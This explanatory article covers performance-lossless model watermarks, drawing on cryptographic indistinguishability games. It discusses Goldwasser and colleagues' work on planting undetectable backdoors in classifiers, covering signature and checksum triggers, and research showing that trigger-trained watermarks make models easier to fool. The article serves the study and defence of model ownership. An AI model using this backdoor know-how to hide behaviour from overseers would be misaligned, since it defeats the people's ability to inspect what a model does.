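# Performance-lossless model watermarks: what the requirement means and when it can be met

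## What is a model watermark, and what does it mean for two models to be indistinguishable?

A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner of an AI model places in the model, in the system that serves it, or in the material it generates. The owner can later use a key to check whether a suspect model or text carries the mark. Many watermarks make the model answer some questions worse. A watermark is performance-lossless when ordinary users lose nothing by it, in a strict sense that comes from cryptography. No efficient party without the key can tell the marked model from its baseline with more than negligible advantage. The baseline is either the same model without the mark or whatever ordinary training would have produced.

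### Why owners mark their models

Large models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. A trained network is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model, adapt it or pass it on. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) points out that licences and access controls are harder to enforce on such files than on ordinary software. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a provider that gives a model to several customers and later finds a copy on a public forum. The provider puts a different mark in each customer's copy so that it can identify who leaked the model.

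Other abuses don't require a copy of the model file. Most commercial models run on the developer's own machines, and customers reach them through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs. In *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) worry about dishonest companies that operate between the developer and the public. Such a company may resell access across borders, pass off a cheap model as a costly one, or run the costly model and present it as its own work.

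There is good evidence for the first two practices. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where half a dozen tenants make their living by reselling Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers ban their use in China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 such resellers through the code of 187 academic papers that had relied on them. It then tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers with a fingerprinting method, which compares a model's answers to crafted questions with the answers of known models. Eleven failed. On a medical benchmark, endpoints advertised as Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 37%, compared with almost 84% for Google's own service. The audit does not cover the other 14 resellers, and the paper treats a fingerprint match as support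 for substitution, not proof, because the method is probabilistic.

A watermark should provide firmer evidence because the owner chose the mark and is the only one who holds the key. The owner of model A can send a specially made input to the suspect service. If the service advertises A but its response lacks the mark, it is probably running a different model. A service that claims to run a model of its own is probably running A if its response contains A's mark.

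A competitor can also copy a model through its API by sending it millions of questions and training a new model on the answers, which is known as distillation or model extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic is an interested party, but a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar charges against six Chinese companies. Such a copier never has the original model's weights, so a watermark helps only if it passes through the answers into the copy.

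### Where a mark can sit

*NWaaS* (An, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing watermarks by whether they are in the model's responses to special inputs, in its weights, or in everything it generates.

A special input of this kind is called a trigger. The owner makes it with the key, and it causes the marked model to give the owner's evidence. Developers usually train this behaviour into the model with the same technique that attackers use to plant a backdoor. They add odd inputs with fixed answers to the training data, such as photographs with a small pattern laid over them and a deliberately wrong label. According to An and colleagues, even the best of these methods shift the boundaries that a classifier draws between its categories. The branch watermark of Zhao and colleagues leaves the model unaltered and adds a separate routine that checks every request. The routine takes over only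 when the request is a trigger. In the simplest version, the service then replies with a sentence that names the owner.

A watermark can also be placed in the weights. Sangeeth and colleagues choose one layer of the network and add to each weight a small multiple of a number from a chaotic sequence, then train the network a little more to repair any damage. Fernandez and colleagues instead shuffle the neurons in a layer and rearrange the connections to the next layer to match, so the network computes the same function. The owner prepares 256 shuffles for each block of the network and applies one of them, which stores one byte. A LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers with two such blocks each, enough for a 64-byte mark. To read the mark, the owner compares the suspect weights with every shuffled version of the original and takes the nearest.

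The third location is the generated outputs. The owner can make a language model favour words from a secret list, or train an image generator to leave a faint pattern that a matching decoder can read. The verifier needs only the text or the picture. This works only for generative models, because a classifier that returns a single label has no room for a hidden signal in its output.

Wherever the mark sits, the literature asks much the same of it, under shifting names:

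- The mark should not make the model worse at its work (fidelity, or utility).
- It should survive later changes to the model, such as further training or the rounding of weights to save memory, and deliberate attempts at removal (robustness).
- Nobody without the key should be able to forge evidence of ownership.
- Verification should succeed on the marked model and fail on others.

*DeepTracer* (2025) states the last demand formally. The check must return 1 with probability 1 on the marked model, and with probability close to 0 on an unmarked one. Papers tend to state the first demand more loosely. *VertMark* (2026) requires the effect on performance to be "as small as possible", and *SEW* (2026) allows a minimal one. Neither phrase sets a limit on how large the effect can be, but a losslessness requirement does.

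### Whose access?

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and see its outputs. White-box access means having the model's full description, including its weights and code. Papers differ in whose access they describe with these terms.

Zhao and colleagues, *VertMark* and *SEW* classify watermarks by the access of the verifier, the person who checks the mark, so a white-box watermark is one that the owner reads from the weights. Other papers use "white-box" to describe the adversary. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study a dishonest trainer who hides a backdoor in a client's model, and a footnote explains that their "black-box" and "white-box" describe the power of the user who tries to detect it. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), a watermark for image-editing models, also considers a white-box adversary,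 who must be unable to detect the mark in either the model or its images. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), a white-box adversary is instead someone who holds the detection key.

Whether a watermark is lossless depends on the adversary's access, which can differ from the verifier's. The neuron-shuffling watermark of Fernandez and colleagues needs a white-box verifier who also has the original weights. But in exact arithmetic, shuffling leaves every output the same, so an adversary who can only send queries cannot detect it. Real computers round, and with 16-bit weights, shuffling alone changed 0.2% of the tokens (word pieces) that the model predicted, while all the paper's methods combined changed 1.77%. Someone who could compare the marked model with the original would therefore see a difference about once in 500 tokens even with shuffling alone.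 The branch watermark's verifier, by contrast, needs only queries, but an adversary who can read the serving code will find an extra routine there.

### The guessing game

Cryptographers define indistinguishability with a game. A referee flips a fair coin, hidden from the player, and connects the player to the marked model on heads or the baseline on tails. The player sends inputs, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and finally outputs 1 for "marked" or 0 for "baseline". By convention, the player may know everything about how the watermark works except the key.

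The player is an algorithm called a distinguisher. In the black-box version of the game, it queries an oracle, which returns answers without showing its internal workings. In the white-box version, the referee gives it the model's full description.

A player that ignores the answers and tosses a coin of its own will be right half the time, so the rate of correct guesses is a slightly misleading score. The standard measure is the distinguishing advantage:

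advantage = | Pr[player outputs 1 when facing the marked model] − Pr[player outputs 1 when facing the baseline] |

Suppose a player says "marked" in 70 of 100 rounds against the marked model and in 50 of 100 rounds against the baseline. Its advantage is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It is right in 70 rounds against the marked model and 50 against the baseline, or 60% of the time. Any player that is right 60% of the time has the same advantage, because when a fair coin picks the model, the chance of a correct guess is one half plus half the difference between the two probabilities of saying "marked". (Some textbooks define advantage as the excess over one half, here 0.1.) A player that is right only 40% of the time also has an advantage of 0.2, since reversing its answers would make it right 60% of the time. A player that always says "marked" has an advantage of 0.

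The definition cannot reasonably require every player's advantage to be exactly zero, because a player with unlimited time could try every possible key until it found a trigger, and one with little time might guess a trigger by luck. The definition allows for both with a security parameter, usually written λ, which sets how hard the scheme is to break. In most schemes, λ is the length of the key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of searching through all keys. Rosulek's textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* estimates that, at 2018 cloud prices, 2^50 processor cycles cost about as much as a cup of coffee, and 2^92 cycles about as much as the United States produces in a year. Keys of 128 bits are common.

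An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, such as λ² or λ³. Trying all 2^λ keys is not efficient. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ⁵ is not, because it shrinks more slowly than 1/λ⁶. An efficient attacker can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is also negligible.

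Two models are indistinguishable when every efficient player has a negligible advantage in telling them apart. They need not be identical. Rosulek illustrates this with two small programs. On each call, one draws a random string of λ bits and reports whether the caller has guessed it, while the other always reports a wrong guess. A caller who makes q guesses has an advantage of at most q/2^λ. With λ = 128 and a trillion guesses, that is about 2^−88, which is less likely than four royal flushes in a row. This bound applies only if the caller cannot read the code, since the code would show which program it is.

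### Tags, signatures and reductions

Several watermarks rely on one of two standard tools for their security. One is a message authentication code (MAC), which computes a short tag from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can check the tag. A MAC is secure if an efficient attacker who has seen tags on many messages of its choice still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for a new message.

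A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, so anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the private key can produce one. This matters when an adversary can read the program that does the checking, because a program that checks MACs has to contain the secret key, while one that checks signatures needs only the public key.

Nobody has proved outright that forging tags or signatures is infeasible. Cryptographers assume it, based on long experience, and derive other claims from it by reduction. A proof by reduction shows how to turn any efficient player who wins the guessing game with more than negligible advantage into an efficient forger. If there are no efficient forgers, there is no such player. Goldwasser and colleagues reason this way about a model that differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid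 signature. A player who finds such an input by queries alone has forged a signature. Their argument does not cover players with white-box access, and they concede that someone who is given this model may be able to work out that it contains a backdoor.

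## Why is unchanged test accuracy not enough?

Similar test accuracy is a much weaker requirement than losslessness, because two models with similar average accuracy can get different inputs right and can behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test set. Yet designers of watermarks usually check fidelity by comparing a model's accuracy on held-out test data with and without the mark, and they consider the mark harmless if the two figures are close.

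### The functionality-preserving condition

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, wrote the accuracy requirement down as a formula. Let M be the unmarked classifier, M̂ the marked one and f(x) the correct label of an input x. A watermarking scheme is functionality-preserving if, for a random input x that has a correct label,

Pr[M(x) = f(x)] ≈ Pr[M̂(x) = f(x)].

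The accuracy requirement is that the marked model be right about as often as the unmarked one. It uses only the sign ≈ and sets no limit on the difference. By contrast, the paper defines its security requirements, such as resistance to forgery, as games that an efficient adversary may win only with negligible probability.

To make the mark, the owner collects 100 abstract images, called trigger images, and gives each a random class label, such as "automobile". The owner then adds two of them to every small batch of photographs used to train the network. The owner can do this from the start or while training a finished model further, and the network memorises the random labels either way. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger images and counts how many answers match the assigned labels. The marked models matched on all 100. Unmarked models matched on 7 when there were ten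 classes and on 1 when there were a hundred, roughly what guessing would give.

Adi and colleagues measured these test accuracies:

| Test data | Unmarked | Marked from the start | Marked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | – |

The differences go in both directions, and all are under half a percentage point. The paper also contains a short proof that the scheme preserves functionality. Suppose the marked model errs on at most a share ε of the inputs outside the trigger set. The n triggers can then raise its overall error rate above ε by at most n divided by the number of possible inputs, which is negligible when that number is large enough. But the bound ε comes from the paper's definition of a backdoor, so the proof assumes that the model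 stays accurate outside the trigger set. Only measurement can show whether a real training run meets that assumption.

Later schemes have had mixed results on the same test. A 2026 revision of *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them on CIFAR-10, using one type of network whose unmarked accuracy is 94.6%. Accuracy was 94.1% with the mark of Adi and colleagues, 93.7% with a "class-feature" watermark published in 2026, and 76.9% with MEA-Defender, a 2024 scheme built to survive the copying of a model through its API. With TOPMark, which Hu and colleagues propose, accuracy stayed at 94.6%.

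TOPMark leaves a classifier's test accuracy unchanged but alters the probabilities it gives to lower-ranked classes. Many classifiers report a probability for each class as well as the most likely label. TOPMark sets aside the most likely class and uses a secret key to split the others into two groups. It then trains the model to give more probability to one group than to the other on trigger images. Accuracy depends only on the top label, so it would be the same however much these other probabilities had changed. It also doesn't show whether someone without the key could detect the change.

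### Averages with a tolerance

Goldwasser and colleagues give a formal version of this weak kind of requirement, which they call statistic-access undetectability. The observer chooses a function q that takes a predicted label and the true label and returns a number. The observer then learns only the average of q over the data. Let Q be the set of functions that the observer may choose from, h the ordinary model, h̃ the altered one, and (X, Y) a random input with its true label. The requirement is that, for every q in Q,

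| E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃(X), Y)] | ≤ ε,

where E denotes the average. To ask for accuracy, the observer chooses the q that returns 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. To ask how often a spam filter blocks legitimate mail, the observer chooses the q that returns 1 only when the prediction is "spam" and the truth is "not spam". Goldwasser and colleagues include this notion for completeness, since some observers may see only a model's average loss, and prove their own results for stronger ones.

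The designer picks the tolerance ε, such as 0.01, and it need not shrink as keys get longer. The function q also never receives the input, so the observer cannot tell which inputs the model gets wrong. With ten classes, everything such an observer could learn follows from a table of 100 numbers showing how often each true class receives each predicted label.

A small change in an average can also hide a large loss for a few users. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) show this in *Reliable Model Watermarking* with a deliberately crude mark for CIFAR-100. They trained the model heavily on ordinary images of one class labelled as another. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled every image of the first class, but overall accuracy fell by only about 1%, because each class makes up 1% of the data. If nothing else changed, no q with values between 0 and 1 could shift by more than 0.01, so the model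 would pass with a tolerance of 0.01 even though it would always be wrong for anyone who needed it for that class.

An outsider could discover this without the key or a copy of the original model, by sending ten images from each of the 100 classes and looking for a class in which every answer is wrong. The crude mark nevertheless survived model extraction better than published schemes did. A designer who looks only at overall accuracy and survival could therefore choose a mark that ruins part of the model.

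### Same score, different answers

Two models can agree on every average of this kind and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose there are 100 inputs, 50 in class "yes" and 50 in class "no". The baseline gets inputs 1 to 10 wrong and the marked model gets inputs 11 to 20 wrong. Each group of ten contains five inputs from each class.

| Inputs | Baseline | Marked model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | wrong | right |
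| 11–20 | right | wrong |
| 21–100 | right | right |

Both models are 90% accurate and make the same number of errors of each type, so every function q the observer may choose has the same average for both. They therefore satisfy statistic-access undetectability with ε = 0. But they give different answers on 20 of the 100 inputs.

Now let a player who knows the baseline's answers, perhaps a customer who saved them before the owner added the mark, send 20 inputs chosen at random with repeats allowed. The player says "marked" if any answer differs from the saved one. Against the baseline this never happens. Against the marked model, each query has an 80% chance of showing no difference, so the chance that all 20 show none is

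0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012.

The player therefore says "marked" in about 98.8% of rounds against the marked model and in none against the baseline, an advantage of about 0.988. If a fair coin picks the model, the player is right about 99.4% of the time. The customer also has a practical complaint, because ten inputs that used to get correct answers now get wrong ones, and the ten that improved may not make up for them.

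Two classifiers with error rates a and b disagree on at least |a − b| of the test inputs and at most a + b (or all of them, if a + b exceeds 1). Adi and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 66.64% and 66.51%, so the two networks could disagree on anywhere from 0.13% to about 67% of the images. Disagreement near the upper end is very unlikely for two networks trained on the same photographs, but the accuracies do not rule it out.

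Papers sometimes define one requirement and measure the other. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, define "utility preservation" by agreement between the two models:

1 − (1/|E|) Σ δ(M(x), M̂(x)) ≤ Δ.

Here E is the test set, |E| is the number of inputs in it, and δ is 1 when the two models give the same answer and 0 when they don't. The left-hand side is the share of test inputs on which the models disagree, so the condition would expose the pair with disjoint errors. But in practice the paper equates the condition with accuracy. The authors added a small square to the corner of 1% of the training images and report an accuracy of about 79% without the mark and 79.47% with it. With those accuracies, the models could disagree on up to about 41% of the test images.

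### Why losslessness preserves accuracy

However, if no efficient player can tell the marked model from the baseline, the two models must have almost equal accuracy. Otherwise, a player could do better than chance in the guessing game by measuring accuracy.

Let ℓ be a loss, which is a function that compares a model's answer with the true label and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. For plain accuracy, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let L(M) be the average loss of a model M over some source of labelled data. Consider a player that takes these steps:

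1. Draw one labelled example (x, y) from the data.
2. Send x to the model and receive the answer a.
3. Compute ℓ(a, y) and output 1 with exactly that probability.

Facing M, this player outputs 1 with probability L(M), because that is the average of ℓ(a, y) over the data. Its advantage in telling M̂ from M is therefore

| L(M̂) − L(M) |,

which is exactly the change in average loss. The player is efficient as long as it can draw the example and compute the loss efficiently. If every efficient player has a negligible advantage, the change in loss must be negligible as well. For a loss that ranges from 0 to some larger number B, the player divides the penalty by B, and the change is at most B times the advantage.

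When the key is random, this argument limits only the average change over keys, so some keys might still make the model worse while others make it better. If the baseline is one fixed model, we can rule this out by considering a player that measures the loss on many examples and outputs 1 if the result is clearly above or below the baseline's known loss. If more than a negligible share of keys caused a noticeable change, this player would have more than a negligible advantage.

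Each condition in the proof is necessary:

- The loss must have a bound. Suppose one input turns up with probability 2^−λ and a wrong answer on it costs 2^λ. That input alone can add 1 to the average loss, although an efficient player would almost never meet it.
- The player must be able to draw the data. Nobody without the key can draw triggers, so the proof gives no assurance about accuracy on triggers, where the marked model answers as the owner has arranged.
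- The player must be able to compute the loss. A penalty that depends on the secret key does not qualify.

Goldwasser and colleagues draw the same conclusion about undetectable backdoors. If ordinary training produces accurate classifiers, the backdoored ones must be accurate too, so inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in the data. But equal accuracy does not make two models indistinguishable. The two models with disjoint errors have equal losses, yet a player with 20 queries can tell them apart with an advantage of 0.988.

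The proof also helps to interpret the older measurements. On CIFAR-10, training with triggers from the start raised accuracy by 0.39 percentage points, so at least 39 of the 10,000 test answers must have changed. A player who knew the unmarked model's answers would be certain to notice after sending the whole test set, so the mark is not lossless if that particular model is the baseline. The comparison is harder if the baseline is whatever ordinary training would have produced, because two ordinary training runs with different random starting points also disagree on some images. That variation can't be separated from the effect of the mark using only a pair of test scores.

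The same argument covers anything else a player can measure efficiently with queries. It applies to the error rate on one group of users, provided the group is not too rare to sample. It also applies to an attack through the API, since a player can run the attack and output 1 if it succeeds. A lossless mark therefore cannot make a model noticeably easier to attack in this way, but a mark that only leaves test accuracy unchanged might.

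### What trained-in triggers change

In an evasion attack, someone makes a small change to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested whether watermarks embedded through training make such attacks easier. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and four published schemes: entangled watermarks (EWE), random smoothing (RS), margin-based watermarking (MBW) and MEA-Defender.

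The last two columns show how often two attacks succeeded. The "universal" attack searches for a single change of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, that fools the model on as many images as possible. The "tailored" attack searches for a separate change of at most 50 pixels for each image.

| Model | Test accuracy | Universal attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.32% | 2.44% | 32.36% |
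| EWE | 95.92% | 83.20% | 84.76% |
| RS | 97.24% | 71.04% | 72.48% |
| MBW | 89.80% | 12.28% | 38.88% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.92% | 67.08% | 80.08% |

The clearest case is RS, where accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which many papers would call negligible, but the success rate of the universal attack rose from 2% to 71%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training on triggers, which teaches the model to let a small pattern decide the answer, whatever else is in the picture. An attacker searching for such a pattern doesn't need the owner's exact trigger, because a rough match also works. The EWE models tended to put the images that fooled them in the class that the owner had assigned to the triggers.

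Random labels, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, do not entirely avoid the problem. MBW also uses randomly mislabelled images, and the universal attack succeeded about five times as often on it as on the unmarked model. Zhu and colleagues add that this figure understates how much the watermark weakens the model, because MBW trains on attacked versions of its triggers and so gains some resistance. When they gave a marked and an unmarked model such training on all their data, the marked one was still easier to fool.

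These attacks optimise the change against the model, which normally requires its weights. Someone with only query access can extract a copy and attack that instead. Changes found on an extracted copy of a MEA-Defender model fooled the original 47.88% of the time, compared with 15.88% for changes found on an unmarked model. All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers and from authors who propose a rival scheme. But the largest increases, of 65 to 80 percentage points, far exceed the standard deviation between runs, which was at most about 13 points.

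Wrong labels also create other security weaknesses. Shao, Li and colleagues point out in *Explanation as a Watermark* (2025) that anyone who learns the trigger pattern can use it to force a wrong answer. An outsider can also collect images that the model misclassifies naturally and present them as their own triggers, which makes ownership unclear. Adi and colleagues guard against such claims by having the owner publish a commitment, a kind of sealed record of the triggers and their labels, before any dispute.

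Owners could try to limit the damage by choosing the labels more carefully, but this can make the watermark easier to remove. Hu and colleagues made triggers by rotating 250 CIFAR-10 images from a single class. When they gave all the triggers the same wrong label, accuracy fell from 93.83% to 82.52%. With random labels it fell only to 91.55%, but further training then almost erased the watermark, reducing the share of triggers that produced the owner's label from 92% to 16%.

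They explain the conflict with a limit on information. A label chosen from C classes can carry at most log C of information, and the more of this the correct class uses, the less remains for an independent mark:

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y_sem) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y_sem).

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, Y_sem the correct class and Y_w the label the owner wants. I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B, and the bar on the left means "given the correct class". The limit matters when the model has to be right about the same inputs that carry the mark. A lossless mark is still possible, because a model can answer incorrectly on triggers that only the owner can find, as branch watermarks do.

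### Marks designed to be harmless

Some designers have responded by removing the wrong labels. Shao and colleagues call a mark harmless if the model performs about as well as before on both ordinary inputs and triggers, and contains no pattern that can force a malicious prediction. They keep each trigger's correct label and place the mark in how the model's output changes when parts of the trigger are missing. The verifier divides the trigger image into parts, blanks out random selections and records the probability that the model gives to the correct class each time. A simple linear model then estimates how much each part contributes. A positive contribution stands for 1 and a negative one for 0, and these bits form the owner's mark.

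To compare this method with backdoors, the paper defines a "harmless degree", the accuracy against true labels on the test set and triggers combined. With 1,024 triggers, this method scores about ten points higher than backdoor marks. Most of that gap follows from the definition, since a backdoored model is designed to mislabel all 1,024 triggers and the test set has only 10,000 images. The measure is also an average over labels, so it misses the same changes that test accuracy misses.

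The method is also not lossless. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 76.38% to between 72.84% and 76.36%, depending on the trigger and the length of the mark. In the worst case, the one-query player from the proof would have an advantage of about 0.035, and more queries would increase it. The method also made GPT-2, a small language model, worse at predicting the next word. Its perplexity on the WikiText dataset (lower is better) rose from 43.33 to 46.97 with a 32-bit mark and to 51.09 with a 128-bit mark.

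Zhu and colleagues instead train the model to correctly label a few hard pictures, and use its success on them as evidence of ownership. They make the pictures with an image generator, choosing ones that clearly belong to a class but that ordinary classifiers get wrong. On Imagenette, the marked model's accuracy was 98.00%, compared with 98.32% for the unmarked model. The universal attack succeeded 2.52% of the time, almost the same as without the mark, while the tailored attack succeeded on 21.20% of images, down from 32.36% without the mark.

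That last result is good for the owner and the users. But a player who has the weights could run the tailored attack on one image and guess "marked" if it failed, which would give an advantage of about 0.11. Losslessness excludes improvements as well as losses because either can reveal which model the player is testing.

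## What exactly does the definition of performance-losslessness demand?

Definition 5 of Zhao and colleagues' paper informally requires that the watermark "only has a negligible impact on the performance of the protected model". The formal version is a black-box form of the guessing game. As written, it also gives the player a tool that exposes almost any working branch watermark, so the definition needs repair before a useful scheme can meet it.

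### Definition 5 and its parameters

Let API_M be a service that answers requests with model M. Let API_M^W be the same service with a watermarking module W and a random key k. The player, A, can query the service and also a trigger oracle called TriggerGen, which takes any prompt and uses k to turn it into a trigger. Zhao and colleagues state the condition in words. As a formula, it says that for every efficient A that runs for time at most t and makes at most q queries,

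| Pr[A outputs 1 with access to API_M^W and TriggerGen] − Pr[A outputs 1 with access to API_M and TriggerGen] | ≤ ε(λ).

A watermark that satisfies this is (ε, t, q, λ)-performance-lossless. The parameters have these roles:

- λ is the security parameter, here the key length.
- q limits the number of queries, counting those to the service and those to the oracle.
- t limits the player's running time.
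- ε limits the distinguishing advantage. The text of Definition 5 says only that the advantage is negligible, but the paper's definition of a secure MAC uses ε(λ) as the upper limit in the same way.

Cryptographers often use t, q and ε as fixed numbers. In *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, Hopper, Molnar and Wagner call a signature scheme (t, q, ε)-unforgeable if every forger that runs for time at most t and requests at most q signatures succeeds with probability at most ε. Such a definition guarantees nothing about forgers that run longer or request more signatures. Suppose a service reveals its mark to anyone who sends a secret 20-bit password. A player who tries 1,000 passwords finds the right one with probability about 0.001, but one who tries a million finds it with probability about 0.95.

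Definition 5 requires the advantage ε to be negligible for every efficient player, so for any t and q polynomial in λ. This excludes a password of fixed length. A random password of λ bits would satisfy the definition, for the same reason that Rosulek's two programs are indistinguishable.

The two services run the same model with the same weights, and the player sees only their answers. Zhao and colleagues do not consider adversaries with white-box access and note that "performance-lossless" in their paper therefore means black-box performance-lossless.

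### One trigger gives the mark away

The trigger oracle makes the game easy to win. The player needs three steps:

1. Choose any prompt, such as "Anna was filling her bird feeders", and ask the oracle for its trigger version.
2. Send the trigger to the service.
3. Output 1 if the reply is the owner's sentence and 0 if it is anything else.

In the paper's simplest scheme, the owner's sentence is "I am model B from owner A!" The marked service always returns it, because the oracle and the service use the same key. The unmarked service returns it only if M answers the prompt with exactly those words. If M does so with probability δ, the player's advantage after two queries is 1 − δ, and a longer key does not reduce it.

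Other versions of the branch watermark have the same problem. For an image classifier, Zhao and colleagues suggest hiding the tag in the picture's least significant bits and having the service return the tag's last bit as its label. An unmarked two-class model would match that bit about half the time, so one trigger gives an advantage of only about 0.5. With 20 triggers, the advantage is about 1 − 2^−20, or 0.999999. The paper's concealed scheme for language models hides the evidence in the choice of words. Reading this evidence requires the key, but a player who knows how M answers can send the same trigger repeatedly and see that the answers have shifted.

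A watermark is meant to let the owner identify the marked service, so the paper's correctness condition requires the owner's check to succeed on the marked service's answer to a trigger and fail on the unmarked service's answer. If the player can obtain triggers and recognise the evidence, a watermark that satisfies this condition cannot satisfy Definition 5.

Two of the paper's other definitions include the same kind of oracle, but it does no harm there because both exclude what the adversary has already queried. In the definition of a secure MAC, only a tag for a new message counts as a forgery. In the definition of an "unaccessible" trigger, the adversary may request triggers but must then produce one for a prompt it has not given to the oracle. Definition 5 includes the oracle without such an exclusion.

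### Two ways to repair it

One fix is to keep the oracle but forbid the player from sending the oracle's triggers to the service. Goldwasser and colleagues use this kind of rule to define a non-replicable backdoor, which outsiders cannot learn to use by studying examples. Their adversary can request any number of backdoored inputs but may not present any of them as its own.

The ban should cover every input built on a prompt that the player has given to the oracle, as the definition of an unaccessible trigger does, and not only the exact texts the oracle produced. In the concealed scheme of Zhao and colleagues, each word of the added text carries one bit of the tag, depending on which half of the vocabulary it belongs to. If the player replaces the last word with a random one, there is about an even chance that the new word belongs to the same half. In that case the tag is unchanged, and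 the input is still a trigger although the oracle never produced it. If the ban covered only exact texts, a few attempts would expose the mark.

The other repair removes the oracle, so the player can query only the service. This is the weaker condition, because a player with an oracle can do everything a player without one can. Any mark that passes with the oracle and the ban therefore also passes without the oracle.

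The reverse is false, and a simple checksum described by Goldwasser and colleagues is a counterexample. The designer divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and draws one secret bit for each group. The program counts the non-negative numbers in each group. An input is a trigger if the count is odd in every group whose secret bit is 1 and even in every group whose secret bit is 0. Any given input is a trigger with probability 2^−n, so a player who has never seen a trigger and sends q inputs finds one with probability at most q/2^n. But a player who knows the groups can work out all n secret bits from a single trigger by counting, and can then turn any other input into a trigger by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. The checksum is therefore lossless without the oracle, but it fails when the player can request even one trigger, a weakness that a secure MAC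 does not have.

A definition without the oracle is enough if the concern is ordinary users, who never see a trigger. In the protocol of Zhao and colleagues, the owner keeps the trigger generator private or opens it only to a trusted third party. But the dishonest companies that the protocol is meant to catch will see triggers, because the owner has to test their services by sending them triggers. The version with the oracle and the ban guarantees that a company that logs these requests can't use the log to help it make new triggers or notice the mark on other inputs.

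Neither version protects against replay, in which the company resends a logged trigger and looks at the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that replay is possible but consider it of limited practical importance. They suggest a service could record the prompts it has seen in triggers so that each trigger works only once.

### Which unmarked model?

Definition 5 compares the marked service with the same model without the mark. Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare an altered model with whatever ordinary training would have produced. Let Train be a training algorithm that draws examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h_n. Let Backdoor be an algorithm that draws examples from the same distribution and returns an altered classifier h̃_n together with a secret key. The alteration is black-box undetectable if, for every D and every efficient player A,

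| Pr[A^{h_n}(1^n) = 1] − Pr[A^{h̃_n}(1^n) = 1] | ≤ n^{−ω(1)}.

Here A^{h} means that A can query h, and n is the security parameter. The string 1^n consists of n ones and conventionally allows A to run in time polynomial in n. The right-hand side is standard notation for a negligible quantity. The probabilities account for the random choices made during training, so h_n is a random draw from the models that Train might return.

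A mark can satisfy this condition and still be obvious to someone who knows the earlier model. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels 128 blurred images. Ordinary training starts from a random point, and the resulting model is equally likely to label each image 1 or 7, independently of the others. The owner draws a random 128-bit key, makes the labels of these images encode it, and leaves everything else as ordinary training would produce it. To check a suspect model, the owner compares its 128 labels with the key. An unrelated model matches with probability 2^−128.

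If the baseline is ordinary training, every player has an advantage of exactly 0, because ordinary training also gives these images 128 random labels. But if the baseline is the particular model the owner had before, each of the 128 labels changes with probability one half. A customer who saved the old answers for ten of the images will see at least one change with probability 1 − 2^−10, so their advantage is about 0.999.

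Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to an existing training method, Random Fourier Features. They run the method faithfully on the data they are given and tamper only with its random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, as is commonly assumed, no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered numbers from honestly generated ones, even with white-box access to the trained model. The baseline has to be a fresh training run, because a model trained earlier with other random numbers would generally give some different answers.

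The implication does hold in the other direction. If M came from ordinary training and the mark is undetectable even when the marked model is compared with M itself, the marked model is also indistinguishable from a random product of that training. Goldwasser and colleagues use this in their signature-based construction, which adds a branch to a trained model.

The right baseline depends on who needs the guarantee. A company that has built software around a model's particular answers needs them to stay the same after the watermark is added. A new customer has no old answers to compare, so it loses nothing if the watermarked model is as good as an ordinary model without a watermark.

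Comparison with ordinary training also has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the training algorithm the designer chooses as the standard, so a mark that makes a good model worse could pass if the standard algorithm produces poor models. Second, the formula gives the player only one model, so it doesn't cover differences that appear only when models are compared with each other. If the owner of the digit classifier used the same key for two models, those models would agree on all 128 blurred images, while two ordinary models would agree on about 64.

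### Three strengths of "unchanged"

Cryptographers faced a similar question when they began to watermark programs, such as those that decrypt messages. Nishimaki (2014), in *How to Watermark Cryptographic Functions*, requires the marked function to be functionally equivalent to the original. Taken strictly, this means both functions give the same output on every input.

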